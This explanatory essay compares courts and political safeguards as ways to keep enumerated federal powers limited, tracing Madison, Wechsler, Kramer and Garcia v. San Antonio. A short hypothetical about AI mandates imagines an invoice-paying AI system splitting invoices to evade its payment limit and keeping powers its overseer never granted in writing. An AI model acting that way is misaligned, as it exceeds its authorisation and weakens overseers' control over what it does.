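# Courts or Politics: Who Keeps Enumerated Powers Limited, in Federations and in AI Mandates

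## What are enumerated powers, and who can enforce their limits?

Enumerated powers are powers that a constitution or other founding document grants by listing them. The holder has only the powers on the list. The best-known example is the United States Constitution, which lists the subjects on which the national government may legislate and leaves most others to the states. Such lists are common in federations, countries in which a central government and regional governments each have the final say over some subjects. Under devolution, by contrast, the central legislature lends powers to the regions and may take them back. According to *Judicial review and the basic architecture of federalism* (Da Silva, 2025), at least 40 per cent of people live in federal states.

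People can also give an artificial intelligence (AI) system a list of the only actions it may take. In either case, somebody has to decide what the list covers, and a government that decides this for itself will probably interpret its powers broadly. American lawyers have long disagreed about how to prevent this. Some trust courts to keep the national government within its list, while others trust national politics because, they argue, the people who run the government have their own reasons to respect the states.

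### The American list

The delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 had lived under British colonial rule and then under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that first joined the states and gave them only a feeble central government. They wanted a national government that could govern without taking over the states' role, and they tried to achieve this largely by listing Congress's powers in Article I, section 8. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Enumerated Powers of the U.S. Constitution* (2006) counts eighteen powers there, including the powers to tax, borrow, coin money, establish post offices and grant patents. The last, the Necessary and Proper Clause, lets Congress make the laws it needs to carry out the other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Powers of Congress* (2016) points out that a law based on this clause must serve some power that the Constitution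 grants elsewhere. The limits of Congress's powers matter greatly to the states because a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

The Tenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1791, reserves to the states or the people all powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the United States nor denies to the states. Lawyers have read this in two ways. On the first reading, the amendment adds nothing, and the limits of federal power are found in the grants themselves. On the second, it keeps Congress out of local matters such as public health and safety, even where one of the grants would otherwise reach them. According to Justia's *Supremacy Clause Versus the Tenth Amendment*, part of an annotated edition of the Constitution, the Supreme Court followed the second reading for a century after Chief Justice John Marshall died in 1835.

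Most modern disputes concern the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over commerce "among the several States". Congress has based criminal, civil rights and environmental statutes on it. A law outside this power may still fall within another, so it is hard to tell from any single clause what Congress cannot do. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that the Commerce Clause did not let Congress require people to buy health insurance. A different majority of five upheld the same requirement under the power to tax, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (2023) recounts.

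Judicial review is a court's power to examine whether an act is lawful and to strip it of legal force if it is not. The US Constitution does not name this power, but the Supreme Court claimed it in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). Much of the literature on judicial review is about individual rights, such as free speech, but the narrower question here is whether a legislature has kept to the subjects assigned to it.

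### A text, an interpreter and a consequence

A working limit on power needs a text that states it, someone with authority to interpret it, and a consequence for exceeding it. A written list of powers supplies only the text.

The limits of an enumerated power can change without any change to its text. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on interstate shipment of goods from factories that employed children, holding that the commerce power did not extend that far. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court overruled *Hammer* and upheld a federal ban on interstate shipment of goods whose makers had worked without minimum-wage and maximum-hour protections. The Court had changed its reading of the Commerce Clause, which had not been amended. A member of Congress in 1918 or 1941 could not have learned from the words alone which bans would stand.

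Loose drafting must explain some of the uncertainty, and a better list would settle more. But the Harvard law professor Richard Fallon, in *Federalism as a Constitutional Concept*, thinks the drafters left important provisions vague by design, because the provisions came out of bargaining between people who wanted a strong national government and people who feared one. Some cases also fit several entries, however carefully the list is worded. Da Silva's example is a carbon tax, which a lawyer could class as environmental regulation, trade and commerce, taxation or a matter of general national concern. If a constitution gives those subjects to different governments, the classification decides which government may act.

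The founders knew that the limits of government powers are hard to define. In *Federalist No. 48*, one of the newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 that urged the states to ratify the Constitution, James Madison discussed the boundaries between the branches of government. He wrote that a legislature's powers are "less susceptible of precise limits" than those of an executive or a court, and that whether a measure stays within the legislative sphere is often "a question of real nicety" (text from The American Presidency Project). Marshall took the same view of the national government's listed powers in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). He wrote that everyone agreed the government was "one of enumerated powers", a line that Justia's *Enumerated, Implied, Resulting, and Inherent Powers* treats as the classic statement of the doctrine. But he expected questions about how far those powers reached to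 keep arising for as long as the system lasted.

The authority to interpret a law is also separate from the power to enforce a ruling. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist No. 78* that the judiciary has "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment", and that it depends on the executive even to give its judgments effect. Some legal systems let a court declare that a law ought to be invalid but leave it to others to decide whether to act on the declaration. Voters can also enforce limits without an official interpreter. If they think that Congress has gone too far, they can vote its members out, but each voter then has to decide what the list of powers permits, and many will never have read it.

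### Two different objections to a federal law

A state that objects to a federal law may be making either of two claims, and people who confuse them muddle the argument over courts and politics.

The first claim is that the law's subject lies outside Congress's powers. *United States v. Lopez* (1995) is the standard modern case. Congress had made it a crime to possess a gun within 1,000 feet of a school. The Supreme Court held that the Commerce Clause did not support the law, because possessing a gun there is not an economic activity with a substantial effect on interstate commerce. The Congressional Research Service calls this kind of restriction an "internal limit" because it comes from the scope of the grant itself. When the claim succeeds, the law is invalid for everyone, so a private citizen with a gun benefits as much as any state does.

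The second claim is that state governments are immune from a federal law that Congress may validly apply to private parties. For example, Congress may impose a minimum wage on a privately owned bus company, and the dispute is over whether a city-run bus service must pay it too. *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*, the 1985 decision in which the Supreme Court relied on national politics to protect the states, was a dispute of this second sort. Here the limit is external to the grant of power, as freedom of speech is. A ban on carrying political pamphlets across state lines would regulate interstate commerce but still violate the First Amendment.

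The two claims have very different effects. If a state wins complete immunity from federal wage law, Congress can still set the wages of every private employer in that state, and the list of subjects Congress can regulate is unchanged. A ruling that wages are not part of commerce would free both the state and the private employers. An argument about who should enforce one limit therefore does not automatically apply to the other. One could reasonably think that states can defend their own budgets well in Congress, but doubt that anyone there will defend the limits of the Commerce Clause when the states have no money at stake.

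State immunity from regulation is easy to confuse with two other doctrines. The anti-commandeering rule forbids Congress to order states to legislate or to administer a federal programme. A wage law is different because it regulates the state like any other employer rather than using it to govern others. State sovereign immunity restricts lawsuits against a state without its consent.

### Settling disputes and guarding the border

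Whoever enforces a list of enumerated powers may have two jobs, which Da Silva calls conflict resolution and border policing. Conflict resolution means deciding a dispute between two bodies that both claim a power. Border policing means stopping a body from exceeding its assigned powers, and it is necessary even when no other body objects.

For decades in twentieth-century Mexico, one party, the Partido Revolucionario Institucional, dominated every level of government and internally settled disputes between levels over who was in charge of what. This ended the disputes but did little to uphold the constitution's division of powers. Regional governments largely dictated policy to the municipalities, even on subjects that the constitution assigned to the municipalities. After one-party rule ended, the courts began to hear such cases and to decide them in favour of local governments wherever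 the constitutional text was clear.

The example is suggestive, though Da Silva warns against drawing too much from it. Mexico had courts with constitutional jurisdiction throughout, but they also failed to enforce the limits on enumerated powers, because the party's dominance kept most disputes from reaching them. An enforcer that acts only on complaints can enforce only the limits that somebody wants to defend.

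Complaints may stop even where parties compete freely. An overstep can suit both levels of government, as when a central government and the regions agree to set up a national securities regulator or a firearms registry on a subject that the constitution leaves to the regions. The centre gains a policy and the regions avoid responsibility for an unpopular or difficult decision, so there is no conflict to resolve. The political scientist Thomas Hueglin regards such agreed departures in Canada and the European Union as a good thing, partly because they promote stability. Da Silva objects that they amend the constitution in practice while bypassing the amendment procedure. The objection seems the stronger view for anyone who values the list of powers as a protection for citizens, since citizens are not party to the agreement. It is harder to say who has lost if one sees a federation mainly as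 a treaty between governments.

### Political safeguards, judicial safeguards and AI mandates

Judicial safeguards rely on courts, which can enforce these limits by declaring an act invalid. Political safeguards, such as representation, elections and parties, give officials a reason to respect the limits without a court order. The original Senate was a political safeguard because state legislatures chose the senators until the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913, so a senator who wanted another term had to keep his state's legislature content. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *U.S. Constitution*, the framers counted on this self-interest to preserve the federal design because they distrusted "parchment barriers", limits that exist only on paper.

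The same terms apply to AI systems with some adjustment. An AI mandate is a stated list of what an AI system is authorised to do, with everything else withheld. Suppose a firm authorises an AI system to pay suppliers' invoices below a certain sum from one account. That authorisation is the text of the mandate, and it does not settle whether the system may pay a late fee or split a large invoice into two small ones. An overseer is a person or body who can widen, narrow or withdraw the mandate, in this case perhaps the finance director. An independent adjudicator is a body that rules on whether an act was within the granted powers, and neither gains from the act nor answers to those who do.

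The overseer has no exact counterpart in a federation. Neither Congress nor the states can change the list of federal powers by ordinary legislation, but the finance director can rewrite the mandate at any time, so an AI mandate is closer to devolution than to federalism. The problem of the border remains, though. If the system splits invoices and the suppliers stop complaining, the director has a reason to let it continue and may never put the wider permission in writing. The system then does things its written mandate doesn't allow, much as in the Mexican municipalities.

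Governments and AI mandates therefore both raise the question of whether the holder of a power, or those who benefit from its use, may be the final judge of its extent. The Kentucky legislature said no in 1798, while protesting against federal laws on aliens and sedition. It resolved that if the national government had the last word on its own powers, the measure of those powers would be its discretion and not the Constitution. In a further resolution in 1799, it condemned several other state legislatures for treating the national government as "the exclusive judge" of what the states had delegated to it (National Endowment for the Humanities, 2018).

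Kentucky's remedy was to let each state judge for itself, but a state gains from a narrow reading of federal power just as Congress gains from a broad one. The Supreme Court is also an imperfect answer, at least from a state's point of view, because it is a branch of the national government, and the President nominates its members and the Senate confirms them. But the justices serve for life, so they owe neither anything once appointed. The political scientist K. C. Wheare, whom Da Silva quotes, asked only for "some impartial body, independent of general and regional governments", and did not insist that it be a court. He mentioned the second chamber of a national legislature as one alternative.

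## How could national politics protect the states without courts?

The American case for political safeguards also begins with the second chamber, which Wheare suggested as a possible umpire. In early 1788 opponents of the Constitution warned that the new national government would absorb the states. James Madison answered in the *Federalist* essays that its officials would have little wish to do so, because most of them would owe their positions partly to the states.

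### Madison's expectations

In *The Federalist 45* (1788), Madison argued that federal elected officials would depend at least partly on state politicians for their election, and so would be more likely to be "too obsequious" towards the states than too overbearing. State legislatures would choose every senator. They would also have a large share in choosing the President, since the Constitution lets each legislature decide how its state picks presidential electors. Voters would choose the House directly, but Madison expected the influential men who sat in state legislatures to sway those elections too.

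*The Federalist 62* (1788), which scholars generally credit to Madison although Hamilton also claimed it, describes how the Senate would give the states a veto. Each state would have an equal vote there, so a bill would need a majority of the people, through the House, and then a majority of the states. Madison called the equal vote a way to preserve the sovereignty the states had kept, and conceded that this requirement would sometimes stop good laws.

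In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison expected members of Congress to favour their home states, just as state legislators put their own counties ahead of their state. If Congress still overreached, he argued, people could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, governors could voice their disapproval, and state legislatures could create obstacles. He predicted that a serious attack on state authority would alarm every state and lead them to plan their resistance together, as the colonies had against Britain. As a last resort, a militia of nearly half a million men could oppose a federal army that he thought could not exceed 30,000.

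This resistance depends on a federal measure being unpopular, and Madison admitted that a lawful measure might be unpopular too. He also thought the people should be free to trust the national government more than their states, though he doubted that it could govern well outside a certain sphere. Popular feeling would therefore do much to determine how much power each level had. An overstep that most voters liked would meet little such resistance.

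The essays were campaign literature, so their claims call for some skepticism. Slonim (2000), in *Securing States' Interests at the 1787 Constitutional Convention*, argues that Madison came to the Convention wanting the states to have little or no part in running the national government. The Virginia Plan, which reflected his thinking, would have let Congress legislate wherever "the separate States are incompetent". Small states, with support from slave states and from other delegates who wanted to preserve state sovereignty, won the states a larger role. In the essays, Madison was promoting this compromise to readers who feared it gave the states too little, although he had wanted them to have less.

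The founders did not offer politics as a replacement for courts either. In *Understanding Federalism* (1994), the law professor Larry Kramer finds wide agreement in the ratification debates that courts would help police the limits of national power. Kramer does not champion judicial safeguards, so his concession is stronger evidence.

### Wechsler's argument about courts

Herbert Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia, drew a conclusion about judges from the states' place in national politics. His 1954 article "The Political Safeguards of Federalism" later influenced the Supreme Court's decision in *Garcia*. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

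1. The states help to choose the national government. Baker (2001), in *Putting the Safeguards Back into the Political Safeguards of Federalism*, lists the means Wechsler had in mind: the states' seats in the Senate, their control over voters' qualifications and congressional districts, and the Electoral College, which elects the President state by state.
2. The people whom voters choose through these arrangements carry state interests into national decisions.
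3. Congress is slow to intrude on the states. By tradition, Wechsler wrote, national action is "exceptional in our polity, an intrusion to be justified by some necessity", so those who want a new federal law must first explain why state law will not do.
4. A court is therefore on its weakest ground when it overrules Congress on the states' behalf, because the states' representatives have already had their chance to stop the law.

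Wechsler accepted that courts must still decide whether a federal statute is constitutional when an ordinary lawsuit raises the question. But he urged judges to hesitate before protecting states from a Congress in which the states had a voice.

Later readers made Wechsler's position more absolute. Tolson (2010), in *Partisan Gerrymandering as a Safeguard of Federalism*, describes him as arguing that courts should not review statutes that encroach on state power. The Center for the Study of Federalism, in its *Flashback Friday*, says he saw no need for federal courts to protect the states. Critics have often attacked this stronger position. Prakash and Yoo, in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Federalism Theories*, argue against the idea that politics can "wholly replace" judicial review of the boundary between federal and state power. Their objection applies better to Jesse Choper,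 who wanted courts to withdraw from such disputes, than to Wechsler. One can think judges have a duty to hear these cases and still think they should be slow to rule against Congress.

### A bill to take over nurse licensing

Suppose a member of Congress introduces a bill to replace the state boards that license nurses with a federal agency. On Wechsler's account, the bill has to get past several people who have reasons to protect the states.

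In committee, the sponsor must explain why the existing boards cannot do the job. In the House, members hear complaints from the state politicians who draw their districts. Senators from less populous states can defeat the bill even if they represent a minority of Americans. The President, who needs to win states to be re-elected, may veto it. If it becomes law anyway, the states can still use Madison's remedies. The state boards can be slow to hand over their files, and governors can tell their staff not to help the new agency.

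The states can stop the bill by defeating it at any one stage, while its sponsor needs approval from the committee, the House and the Senate, and then either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. This advantage applies only to new laws. Once Congress has created the agency, its defenders can use the same stages to block a repeal.

Each obstacle also works only if the person who can object cares about the state's *government*, as distinct from its people. Many nurses might prefer one national licence that let them work anywhere. A senator who wanted to please them would vote for the bill, and the state board would be abolished with the support of the state's representatives.

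Against Wechsler's second premise, Kramer uses an example devised by Michael McConnell, another law professor. It shows that a national decision may satisfy fewer people than separate state decisions, even when every representative votes as constituents wish. Take two states of 100 people each. In the first, 70 people want to ban smoking in public buildings; in the second, 40 do. A single national vote produces a ban that pleases 110 people and displeases 90. If each state decides for itself, the first bans smoking and the second does not, which pleases 130 people, 20 more than the national ban, and displeases 70.

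Kramer adds that members of Congress have a motive to take work away from state officials. Members get the credit for a service they bring to their district through a federal programme, but they have to share or forgo it if they leave the service to the state. Madison's design dealt with this rivalry by making senators answer to state legislatures. A legislature that wanted to keep its nursing board could threaten to choose a different senator.

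### The Seventeenth Amendment

The Seventeenth Amendment removed that threat in 1913 by letting voters choose senators. States still have equal votes in the Senate, but state governments no longer decide who casts them. This objection to Wechsler's first premise is hard to answer. According to Kramer, Wechsler mentioned the amendment only briefly, though he was writing four decades after it passed.

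The other items in the premise have also weakened. Constitutional amendments, voting rights laws and court rulings have left states little freedom to decide who votes. Wechsler himself thought the power to draw House districts mattered little for federalism, and Congress can override the states' choices. Presidential elections are now popular contests in which the winner usually takes all of a state's electors, so candidates appeal to its voters and have little reason to appeal to its legislature.

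The history of the Senate complicates the objection, however, because the state legislatures had been losing control of senators long before 1913. They used to instruct their senators how to vote, but they could not recall a senator during his six-year term. Most state legislators faced re-election every year or two and had other concerns by the time his term ended. Some senators resigned as a matter of honour after their legislatures censured them, but that custom faded, and by 1860 instructions no longer had much effect.

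Political parties then took over the selection. From the 1830s, state party conventions began to endorse Senate candidates, and voters elected state legislators who had pledged to support one of them. Primary elections replaced many of the conventions after 1888. Under a system Oregon introduced in 1909, state law required the legislature to elect the winner of the popular vote. The Seventeenth Amendment completed a shift to popular election that was already far along.

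The Senate resisted the Seventeenth Amendment for a time and gave way partly because state legislatures were calling for a constitutional convention. Reformers were mainly concerned with corruption in the selection of senators, and federalism was a secondary issue. The episode fits poorly with Madison's theory, which needs state politicians to guard their institution's power over the national government, because many of them campaigned to give that power up.

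Yet the states kept much of their power after 1913. Eighty years later, Kramer noted that states still made most of the law on contracts, property, crime, education, insurance and family life, and still licensed occupations. If the states had depended on choosing senators for protection, we would expect them to have lost far more. Kramer replies that the Seventeenth Amendment objection defeats Wechsler's explanation but doesn't show that politics fails to protect the states, because politics protects them in another way.

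That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Congress may leave nurse licensing alone only because nobody in Washington has wanted to take it over. If so, the survival of the state boards is weak evidence that they are well protected. Kramer needs to show how state officials could dissuade a Congress that did want to take over licensing.

### Kramer's links between state and national politicians

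He starts with a time when Madison's own plan failed. Madison and Thomas Jefferson were behind Kentucky's protest of 1798 and a similar one from Virginia, and they hoped other states would join in. Ten state legislatures rejected the appeal, and the other four did nothing. Madison and Jefferson then turned to their new Republican Party, which organised opposition across the country and won Jefferson the presidency in 1800.

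Kramer concludes that Madison misjudged how elections would change relations between the state and national governments. The colonies had elected nobody to the British Parliament, so colonial politicians could unite against it. In the new republic, the same voters chose both state and national politicians, who soon found that they could help one another. In *Putting the Politics Back Into the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2000), Kramer argues that this cooperation preserved the states' voice after the natural antagonism Madison had counted on faded.

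**Parties.** From about the 1820s to the late 1950s, candidates for Congress relied on state and local parties for people to knock on doors, hand out pamphlets and report what voters were saying. The parties could supply these people largely because they had jobs and favours to offer. A successful candidate therefore owed something to the governor or the local party leader, and would need their help again. If the governor objected to the nursing bill, the member had a reason to listen, whatever the merits of state licensing.

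Kramer thinks this worked because American parties were weak. They cared more about winning elections than about any programme, so politicians who disagreed on policy still campaigned for each other. They also had no central leadership that could command the state parties. A disciplined national party might have supported the nursing bill and told its governors to accept it.

Party ties can also help the national government at the states' expense. Kramer borrows a comparison from the historian Eric McKitrick. During the Civil War, Republican governors in the North worked closely with Lincoln's administration because they wanted the party to win at both levels. The Confederacy had no parties, and its governors held up troops and munitions to protect their own authority. The Northern governors' cooperation helped win the war but also greatly enlarged national power. Kramer accepts this but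 replies that federalism does not require the states to win every time.

By 1994 the party link had weakened. Candidates could reach voters through television and direct mail, hire their own consultants and raise money from interest groups. National party committees had also taken over some of the work that state parties once did, although the state parties were starting to catch up. Kramer said then that it was too soon to know how much influence the states had lost.

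The parties have since become more ideological, so one of the conditions his account relied on no longer holds. Jessica Bulman-Pozen, in *Partisan Federalism* (2014), argues that competition between polarised parties now leads state officials to demand autonomy and to fight federal programmes from within. A Democratic nursing bill would give Republican governors a partisan reason to resist and Democratic governors one to go along. This brings back some of the antagonism Madison expected, but the states would be unlikely to act together.

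**Shared careers.** When Kramer's article appeared in 1994, about half of House members had begun as state legislators, and many federal administrators had also trained in state government. They tend to understand what a state board does and may still have friends there. This link is probably weak on its own. A former state legislator in Congress gains nothing from the board's survival, and may have more to gain from a bill that threatens the board.

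**State lobbying.** National associations of state and local officials, such as the National Governors Association and the US Conference of Mayors, follow federal bills and coordinate responses. They could alert every state to the nursing bill before the committee voted, which solves part of the problem that Madison and Jefferson faced in 1798. Kramer doubts that the associations' arguments alone would move many votes against a well-funded private lobby. Members told him that to win support in Congress, they sent a state or local official from the congressional member's own district to ask for it. State lobbying therefore depends on the other links for much of its influence.

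Congress relies on state officials to run many of its programmes, especially in housing and welfare. It has the money and the final say, but it cannot realistically replace them all with federal staff. The state officials know how the programmes work in practice, members of Congress ask them for help with constituents' problems, and private groups that deal with them regularly may defend them in Washington. Madison partly foresaw this in 1788, when he predicted that state officers would generally collect the national government's internal taxes.

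This link might change the nursing bill the most. A new federal agency would need investigators in every state and the records of every licensed nurse, and the state boards already have both. The sponsor might well settle for national standards that the boards administer with federal money. But Congress can bypass the states where it is willing to pay for its own staff, as Kramer says it has done in areas such as occupational safety.

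The compromise would keep the state boards open but give Congress the power to decide who may be a nurse. Kramer might not call that a failure. He thinks a federation can work without fixed subjects for each level, as long as regional politicians do not owe their positions to the centre and can win some share of power. He says the list of powers in the Constitution "ceased to do any real work long ago". The political links he describes give governors and state boards a say in how the two levels divide the work, but they give nobody a reason to ask whether nurse licensing is on Congress's list. If federal money satisfies the governor, the governor will not defend a nurse who objects that Congress has no such power.

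## What did Garcia v. San Antonio decide, and on what reasoning?

*Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* was a dispute over transit workers' overtime. In February 1985 five justices of the Supreme Court overruled a 1976 precedent and adopted much of Wechsler's argument. They left one kind of limit on federal power mainly to the sort of political bargaining that Kramer would later describe.

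### Overtime in San Antonio

San Antonio bought a privately owned transit company in 1959 and ran it without outside help for about a decade. By 1970 the system needed federal subsidies to keep going, and it received more than $51 million over the next ten years. In 1978 the city transferred it to a county-wide public body, the San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets a national minimum wage and makes employers pay extra for overtime. Congress at first exempted state and local governments. It extended the Act to public hospitals, schools and many transit systems in 1966, and to nearly all other state and local employees in 1974. A group of states and cities then sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976).

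They accepted that Congress could set wages for private employers, but claimed that the states were immune because they were governments. Justice William Rehnquist agreed, writing for the majority that a state's power to set its own employees' pay was an attribute of sovereignty, and that Congress could not use the Commerce Clause to displace the states' choices "in areas of traditional governmental functions". He listed fire prevention, police protection, sanitation, public health, and parks and recreation as examples, but gave no general definition of these functions.

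The states and cities had alleged serious costs. California, for instance, said it had cut its highway patrol training from 2,080 hours to 960 because it could not afford the cadets' overtime. Rehnquist thought the exact sums did not matter, because Congress had intruded by taking over the decision itself.

Four months after that ruling, San Antonio's transit system told its employees that it no longer owed them overtime under the federal Act. In 1979 the Labor Department concluded that it did. The transit authority asked a federal court to declare it immune, and on the same day an employee named Garcia and several colleagues sued for their overtime pay. The trial court sided with the authority twice. Its judge remarked that anyone distinguishing transit from the protected functions would have to recognize a traditional function on sight without being able to describe it.

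All sides accepted that Congress could regulate a private bus company's wages, so the dispute was only about state immunity.

### Blackmun's change of mind

Justice Harry Blackmun had cast the fifth vote for the 1976 decision, though he admitted to some unease about where it might lead. David Louk, in *Repairing the Irreparable* (2016), uses the justices' private papers to trace how Blackmun came to overturn it. After the first hearing in *Garcia*, Blackmun voted for the transit authority, and Chief Justice Warren Burger assigned him the opinion. Blackmun's clerk, Scott McIntosh, tried to write a standard the lower courts could use and came to doubt that one existed. A few weeks before the term ended, Blackmun told his colleagues that he had switched sides.

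Blackmun's new draft would have let Congress burden the states as long as it placed the same burden on private parties, without overruling *National League of Cities* outright. He reasoned that when a law treats states and private employers alike, the employers' political opposition helps protect the states too. Justices Lewis Powell and Sandra Day O'Connor then wanted the parties to argue whether the 1976 precedent should stand. Blackmun warned Powell that if the Court asked that question, it might well overrule the precedent.

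Blackmun's 1985 opinion overruled *National League of Cities* and dropped the draft's equal-treatment rule. That rule would have given judges something fairly definite to enforce, and the final version put nothing in its place.

### The trouble with "traditional" functions

Blackmun made two arguments, one about the 1976 test and one about the design of the national government. He first argued that judges could not apply the test. Over eight years, lower courts had held that immunity from federal regulation covered a state's licensing of drivers, a highway authority and a city's airport, but not a state's regulation of traffic, a mental health facility or Puerto Rico's telephone system. Blackmun could find no principle that explained these results.

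The Supreme Court had struggled to draw a similar line when deciding which state activities were immune from federal tax. In 1911 it said that supplying a city with water was not an essential function of government. In 1937 it said the opposite, although the legal standard had not changed. It abandoned the distinction in 1946, after about forty years. Blackmun accepted that courts can often refine a vague standard case by case, but he cited this history because he thought they had already tried that here and failed.

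He also rejected other versions of the test. A historical version would need a cutoff date for deciding which functions count as traditional, and any date would be arbitrary. Rehnquist had listed public parks as traditional, but the Court had observed in 1893 that people then living could remember when taking land for a park would have seemed a novel use of power. A version that protected only "necessary" services might protect almost nothing, because a state can usually pay a private firm to provide them.

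Justice Blackmun's deeper objection was to limiting immunity to traditional functions. Voters in a state may want their government to take on something new, as San Antonio's did when it bought the buses. Under that limit, they would pay more for the new service than for an old one, and unelected judges would decide which functions count as traditional.

Powell, in dissent, called the list of lower-court rulings unhelpful. He said several of the cases did not depend on defining a governmental function, and the courts had ruled on particular facts without classifying whole activities. He also read *National League of Cities* as a test that balanced the federal interest in a law against the harm to the states, as Blackmun himself had in 1976. That reading makes the rule more flexible but hardly more predictable.

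Powell's point about the tax cases is better. In those cases, the Court gave up sorting state functions but did not leave the states' immunity from federal tax entirely to Congress. A bad test is a reason to look for a better one, and Blackmun's draft shows that he had a candidate. His conclusion that courts should mostly stay out therefore depended on the argument about the design of the national government.

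### The states' place in the national government

Blackmun started from the text of the Constitution, which takes many powers away from the states and names very few things that Congress may not do to them, such as changing a state's territory without its consent. The states keep whatever the Constitution has not transferred or forbidden, but a judge cannot tell from this where the boundary lies. He concluded that the framers had protected the states chiefly by giving them a role in choosing the national government, citing Madison, Wechsler and Choper. State interests, he wrote, are "more properly protected by procedural safeguards" than by limits that judges create.

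Justice Blackmun acknowledged that the Seventeenth Amendment and other changes might have reduced the states' influence in the federal political process. But he thought the record of modern legislation showed that the process still protected the states' interests, and he cited figures to support this.

Federal grants to states and localities had grown from $7 billion to $96 billion a year in 25 years, and paid for about a fifth of their spending. Prices more than tripled over that period, so the real increase was closer to fourfold. That is still large, and it shows that state and local officials can get things from Congress. But members of Congress give up no power when they vote for a grant, and they can attach conditions to the money. A government that relies on Washington for a fifth of its budget may also be slower to object when Washington exceeds its powers.

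Blackmun's figures for transit are more relevant to the case. Congress gave local transit systems over $22 billion during the two decades in which it extended the wage law to them. In its first two financial years, the San Antonio authority received $12.5 million in federal operating grants and $10.1 million in fares. Even after paying overtime, it may well have been better off than if Congress had left transit alone. Yet Blackmun conceded in a footnote that the wage law would have been valid without any aid. The aid shows how Congress treated transit systems, but it is poor evidence that the wage law did not intrude, because Congress can intrude and also compensate for it.

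The exemptions are better evidence, because they show Congress regulating an activity and sparing the states. Blackmun named six statutes with express or implied exemptions:

- the Federal Power Act, which regulates interstate electricity sales
- the National Labor Relations Act, which protects workers who form unions
- the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act, which deals with the internal affairs of unions
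- the Occupational Safety and Health Act
- the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which covers pensions
- the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law

Blackmun did not count the statutes that did bind the states, so his list of exemptions cannot show how often Congress held back. The Sherman Act is also an odd choice, because his authority for that exemption was *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Court itself read the exemption into the Act.

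Powell predicted that interest groups would now urge Congress to extend the federal laws on labour relations, workplace safety and pensions to the states. Congress has largely left the states' exemptions from those laws in place, which is evidence for Blackmun's view.

Even so, a long list of exemptions shows only that state governments have done well in Congress. Powell thought this success was irrelevant to whether politics was the right way to enforce a constitutional limit, and that seems correct. If a law's subject lies outside Congress's powers, exempting the states does nothing for the private citizens the law still binds.

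Blackmun's claim that the political process ensures that "laws that unduly burden the States will not be promulgated" has a further problem, because he offered no separate measure of an undue burden. Without one, a law's passage can always be taken as proof that its burden was acceptable, so no statute could count against the claim.

### What the majority left to judges

Blackmun left the states some recourse to the courts. He made an exception for limits that come from "the delegated nature of Congress' Article I powers", so judges may still decide whether the enumerated powers cover a law's subject. The transit authority had not argued that the law fell outside those powers, so the case could not have settled that question. Ten years later the Court relied on this kind of limit in *Lopez*.

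When the Court left the protection of state powers mainly to the political process in *Garcia* (1985), it seemed to be giving up little, because judicial review protects no one if the court always finds that a subject falls within Congress's enumerated powers. Lawrence Hunter and Ronald Oakerson, in a chapter of the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Federalism and the Constitution* (1987), note that from 1936 to 1976 the Court did not overturn a single act of Congress for intruding too far on the states' powers.

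Blackmun's other reservation concerned state immunity itself. He wrote that any limit judges place on Congress's commerce power over the states must make up for "possible failings in the national political process", so a court might step in if the process had shut the states out. He did not describe such a failing and found none in this case. He also cited *Coyle v. Oklahoma* (1911) as an example of the limits he was declining to define. In that case, the Court held that Congress could not tell Oklahoma where to put its capital.

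Powell replied that judges would need a standard for deciding when politics had failed, and that any standard would face the objections Blackmun had made to "traditional" functions. This is a fair objection to the published opinion, but it would have been weaker against the draft, because a judge can usually tell from a statute whether it puts a burden on states that private parties do not share.

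### The dissents

Powell wrote the main dissent, which Burger, Rehnquist and O'Connor joined. He objected that the majority had made federal politicians "the sole judges of the limits of their own power", much as Kentucky's legislators had feared in 1798. He pointed out that nobody thinks individual rights need no protection from courts just because Congress consists of individuals. He also revived an argument Rehnquist had made in 1976. The Court had struck down statutes that reduced the President's authority even though a President had signed them. If a President's consent could not save those laws, it was hard to see why the states' supposed consent, through their members of Congress, should save this one.

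Blackmun's best answer is that the majority did the judges' job of interpreting the Constitution when it read the Commerce Clause and found no exemption for traditional functions. The text protects freedom of speech but does not mention immunity for a city's buses. This answers the comparison to individual rights better than the comparison to Presidents. One of the cases about Presidents concerned the power to dismiss officials, which the text does not mention either. The Court had inferred that power from the structure of the government, as it had inferred state immunity in 1976.

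Powell also doubted the majority's account of how politics protects the states. He argued that senators no longer depended on state legislatures, local parties had weakened, and members of Congress increasingly answered to national interest groups. Blackmun's reply was the record of grants and exemptions, despite its weaknesses. Powell also thought that democratic self-government worked best in town councils and state legislatures, where citizens could reach the people in charge, and that the majority had looked only at Washington. Blackmun had a stronger response available on this point, since under the 1976 rule judges decided which of a town's choices deserved protection, and the town's voters could do nothing about it.

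O'Connor, in a dissent that Powell and Rehnquist joined, concentrated on the growth of the commerce power. In the eighteenth century most goods stayed near where they were made, so a power over interstate commerce left a great deal to the states. In a national economy almost everything affects interstate commerce, and the Court had allowed Congress to regulate almost anything that does. The limits of the commerce power itself therefore restrained Congress very little. She wrote that only Congress's "underdeveloped capacity for self-restraint" still protected the states.

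O'Connor gave examples of federal laws that politics had not stopped. One restricted the age at which states could retire law enforcement officers, and another required state utility commissions to consider certain standards. She wanted courts to weigh a state's autonomy whenever Congress regulated the state directly. This remedy is less persuasive than her account of the problem, because the majority could answer that judges have no common measure for state autonomy and the national interest in, for example, paid overtime. O'Connor admitted that clear lines were hard to draw but thought the Court had a duty to try.

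In a one-paragraph dissent, Rehnquist admitted that the tests he, Powell and O'Connor favoured were not identical, but said the transit authority should win under any of them. Blackmun could fairly have taken this as support for his position, since even the justices who wanted state immunity had not settled on how to define it.

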